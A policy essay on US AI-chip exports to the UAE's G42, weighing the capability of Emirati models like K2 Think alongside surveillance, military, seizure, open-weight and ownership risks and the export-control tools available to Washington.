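K2 Think's developers reported in September 2025 that it scored 90.8 percent on the 2024 edition of AIME, the American mathematics contest. The score was excellent for a model with 32 billion weights, but even then it was little guide to how far the model was from the frontier. *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*, a paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, disputed the wider claims for the model. It found that about half the problems in one of the mathematics tests were also in K2 Think's training data. K2 Think also chose the best of three answers with help from another model, while its competitors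 had one attempt. In the Zurich group's own tests, it did worse than GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI.

MBZUAI's K2 Think V2, from January 2026, has more than twice as many weights and a base model that the university trained itself. But it still came from the small K2-V2 training run, and the best American models have improved a lot since its release. AIME can't measure the gap well, because the best models now solve nearly all its problems. Training compute is a better guide, and it suggests that the Emirati models are well behind. Better methods narrow the gap somewhat, since developers now get much more out of each operation than they could in 2023.

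### What G42 cannot buy from Nvidia

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that chips alone aren't enough to train competitive models, and that many of the countries buying them lack talent. The UAE is unusually dependent on foreign talent. According to a workforce report cited by Just Security, only about 15 percent of its AI talent was educated in the country, compared with more than 50 percent in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States. Just Security expects the Iran war to make recruitment harder, because foreign engineers can leave the UAE more easily than people with family and citizenship there.

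Software is another difficulty. MBZUAI's engineers have trained a 70-billion-weight model on Nvidia chips and automated much of the recovery from faults. But a run on 35,000 chips fails more often than a run on a few thousand, and each failure leaves more chips idle. G42 could solve this with time and help from Nvidia. Data may be a harder problem, because the leading developers have spent heavily on expert-written problems and realistic practice tasks that they don't share. The Emirati teams have relied on public data and on answers from other companies' models, which makes it difficult to overtake those companies.

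Electricity is less of a problem for a single large cluster, since 35,000 chips need only about 100 megawatts. G42 plans to supply the campus with nuclear, solar and gas power, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Power would become a serious constraint if G42 tried to keep up with sites that double in size every seven months.

Gulf buyers may not want to build their own AI models. Just Security finds that most new deals in the region apply existing AI. G42 is working on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander, and the oil company Saudi Aramco is developing industrial applications with IBM. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models. EconoTimes reports that the Emirati government wants AI agents to handle half of its sectors, services and operations by 2028. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao,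 wants to sell AI services abroad. All of these applications and services could run on American or Chinese models.

This shift toward applications makes an Emirati rival to OpenAI less likely, at least for the next few years. But it could be temporary, since companies that can't get enough chips have good reason to say they prefer applications. Some fears about G42's chips also don't depend on training models.

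### Surveillance and military use

Adamson describes the UAE as an authoritarian country that has used technology to spy on its citizens and has done little to address concerns about this. G42 has been linked to ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials considered the app a government spying tool, and the Associated Press then found that G42 was the registered shareholder of the company behind it. The app's makers denied spying, but Apple and Google removed it from their stores.

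Surveillance needs little compute. If each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents spends ten minutes a day on the phone, that makes about 1.8 million hours of speech a day. If an H100 can transcribe speech 100 times faster than people talk, it can process 2,400 hours a day, so about 760 H100s could transcribe every call. G42 would need about 300 GB300s for the same work, less than 1 percent of its first license. Searching the transcripts for political opinions would take more chips, but probably not a large cluster.

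A limit on chips therefore can't prevent surveillance unless it is low enough to prevent almost every other use too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy make a similar point about nuclear weapons modeling and advanced intelligence analysis, for which tens of thousands of chips are enough. They think restrictions at that level are impractical because so many customers can already rent that much computing remotely. The Emirati security services could also have used older chips or Chinese equipment. These are good reasons not to expect export controls to stop surveillance, but they are weaker reasons for selling the government better tools without asking how it will use them.

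Military use is more openly part of the new policy. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a license, and their exemption has no end date, unlike G42's. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the rule also lifts some restrictions on missile-related uses and on Americans who support Emirati drone programs. The ban on military-intelligence uses remains, but it applies to countries such as China and Russia, not the UAE.

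Supporters can reply that the UAE is a military partner that fought on the American side against Iran, and that better drones and analysis help it fight. Critics point to Sudan, where United Nations experts said there were credible allegations that the UAE had armed the Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of mass killings. The UAE denies arming the group. No public evidence shows that anyone has used G42's new American chips for surveillance or in a war, but the first batch arrived only in May 2026, and such uses would probably be secret.

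G42's promised monitoring system would not necessarily reveal uses such as an Emirati ministry analyzing its own citizens' messages. Jacob Helberg said the system would rule out improper access, but by that he meant breaches of US export rules, according to The National (2026). Such analysis may not breach those rules.

### Bargaining power over Washington

Just Security expects the July rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. The UAE's investment in the United States already gave any administration that wants the money a reason to treat G42 gently. The country has pledged $1.4 trillion, more than two and a half times its annual economic output of about $540 billion, according to Fortune (2025). MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, was also one of the first four investors in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for US data centers, Adamson notes.

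The Trump family's business with Emirati investors may add to that influence. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite a Bloomberg estimate that the digital currency MGX used to invest in Binance could earn the family about $30 million a year. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Helberg denied such deals had bought access to chips, arguing that the administration wants to export them anyway.

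According to TNW, G42 has made most of the concessions. It removed Huawei's equipment and agreed to let Washington monitor its clusters, yet its license-free access still expires in April 2027. G42's well-known alternatives to Nvidia are all American too (Semafor names AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm), so switching to one of them would not free it from US export rules. Al Otaiba insists that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and isn't hedging. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant minister, sounded less committed in 2024. According to Adamson, he said that countries caught between the United States and China were trying to learn from the "UAE model".

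Each side needs the other, and the balance could shift as American companies build more in Abu Dhabi. A company with $10 billion of equipment there will lobby against any US measure that might anger its host. The UAE gets this influence from American-owned chips, so limiting G42's own purchases would not reduce it much.

### Seizing American-owned chips

If American companies received their reported share, 400,000 chips a year, one year's deliveries would equal about a million H100s in computing power, four times G42's share. In a crisis, the Emirati government could take over those chips and would then have the kind of cluster that the agreement was supposed to keep under American control.

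No government is known to have seized an American AI data center, but Russia did something similar with aircraft. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russian airlines kept more than 400 planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies. They flew many of them for years without the manufacturers' official support, partly by taking spare parts from other planes. Seized chips would also keep working. The data center's operator could erase its software and withhold the keys to its models, but a capable team could install other software and train or run models of its own.

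Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reply that nationalizing several companies' data centers and combining them "would not be straightforward." The buildings may use different chips and networks, and the foreign staff who run them might leave. The UAE also has much more to lose than Russia had by 2022. It relies on American forces for protection against Iran, and its sovereign funds hold assets in the United States that Washington could freeze. Seizure therefore seems very unlikely while relations are good. A change of government or a bitter dispute could make it more likely, and either could happen during the decades a data center is supposed to operate.

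The UAE government could benefit without taking formal ownership of a data center. It could demand that an American operator reserve part of its capacity for Emirati agencies, and delay building permits until the operator agreed. Companies might accept such terms quietly, which makes such pressure more plausible than an armed seizure.

### Open models that anyone can download

G42 could also train a strong model and publish the weights. Nobody could recall them afterwards, and users could remove the restrictions the developer had trained into the model. Emirati institutions already publish much of their work, including Falcon and K2 Think. In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started, and Xiao called "frontier open models" essential (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The South China Morning Post describes a UAE strategy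 of exporting language models to countries that Western products serve poorly, and publishing weights would suit that strategy too.

Emirati open models such as K2 Think add little risk so far, because criminals can already misuse stronger models published by Chinese developers. The risk would grow if G42 used its new chips to train an open model clearly better than the others, but current Emirati results suggest it isn't close to doing so.

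The US government is also ambivalent about open models. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release them, partly so that other countries would not build on Chinese ones. An Emirati model trained on Nvidia chips might serve the same purpose. No current US export rule would stop G42 from publishing such a model, even if G42 became an American company.

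### Limits on chips and ownership shares

The most direct way to limit local capability is to limit the number of chips, as the Diffusion Rule would have done. That limit is gone. Morgan Lewis reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer plans to replace the rule. G42's limit of 35,000 chips ended when its license requirement did, but Humain's limit still applies because Saudi buyers need a new license for every additional chip.

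The UAE agreement instead divides the chips by share, with a reported four fifths going to American companies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes critics' complaints that Washington had raised the total from an earlier proposal of 100,000 chips a year without demanding more security in return. Qatar's agreement of November 2026 reportedly takes the same approach. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) collects reports that the country may import 300,000 chips through 2028, with a third for its state-backed company Qai and two thirds for data centers run by US companies.

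An American majority keeps most of the computing under companies that are subject to US courts. But the July rule does not include the four-fifths share. If G42 bought 300,000 chips in a year while American companies hesitated because of the war, nothing in the rule would stop it. The governments may still treat the share as a political promise, and American officials could complain if G42 broke it. The share will mean less if G42 becomes a US company, since its chips might then count as American.

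Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also recommend dividing chips among several local companies, so that no single company has enough to train a leading model. A second Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), though its expansion includes a site in the United States. At the same ratio of 2.5, the 16,000 chips would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents, too few to train a leading model.

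Dividing chips among companies works best when they are real competitors. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, and the state could ask other companies to cooperate. The companies would still have to connect distant clusters or move the chips, which would take time and probably attract attention. No US rule requires dividing chips this way today, and the July exemption instead favors G42 over other Emirati companies.

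### Turning G42 into a US company

The July rule doesn't define "US company", so G42 could try to meet the April 6, 2027 deadline in several ways. It could set up a parent company in Delaware within days and keep the same owners. It could also move its headquarters or sell most of its shares to Americans. Only a sale would change who profits from the company, and Emirati shareholders might still control it afterward if they kept special voting rights.

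In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary, the executives were also considering forming a new company in the United States but had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment. Its investors already include two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, as well as Mubadala.

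An American majority owner could appoint directors, read internal records and dismiss managers who broke US law. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favored joint ventures or American subsidiaries for this reason. They also warned that US ownership would leave unclear which country had final authority over the AI systems in a data center. G42's buildings and most of its staff would remain in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law. If a ministry ordered surveillance that was legal there, an American owner might have to choose between complying and losing the business.

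The UAE also seems unlikely to give up real control of a company that its national security adviser chairs and that serves its government. More likely, Americans would own most of the shares and Emiratis would keep a veto over important decisions, and BIS would have to decide whether that is enough. BIS can change its list of approved buyers at any time, whoever owns them, so TNW is a little too optimistic when it argues that ownership is attractive to G42 because it is the only arrangement that doesn't need renewing.

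For now, the deadline is the binding safeguard. BIS can ask for regular reports or limits on government use before it accepts G42's new structure or extends the exemption, but it has not said that it will.

### Withholding the next generation

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say that chips need replacing after three to five years, and they consider the threat to withhold new ones the strongest American tool. The United States can still make that threat, because BIS could remove G42 from the list and no other country can supply comparable chips in large numbers.

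With old hardware, G42 would quickly fall behind in a race to the frontier, and foreign customers would notice. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a cluster that matches it today will have about 3 percent of the largest site's computing power in three years.

But old chips remain useful. Egan cites research showing that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which over three years reduces it by a factor of more than 20. An unchanged cluster could therefore train much better models in 2029 than in 2026 if its engineers kept up with published research. The 300 chips that could transcribe the country's phone calls could also still do so.

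The threat is also less credible now that officials can't quietly delay a shipment. Nvidia and the American companies on the campus would probably oppose removing G42 from the list. Washington might remove G42 if it were caught sending chips to China, but it is much less clear that Washington would do so because the Emirati government had used its own chips to watch its citizens.
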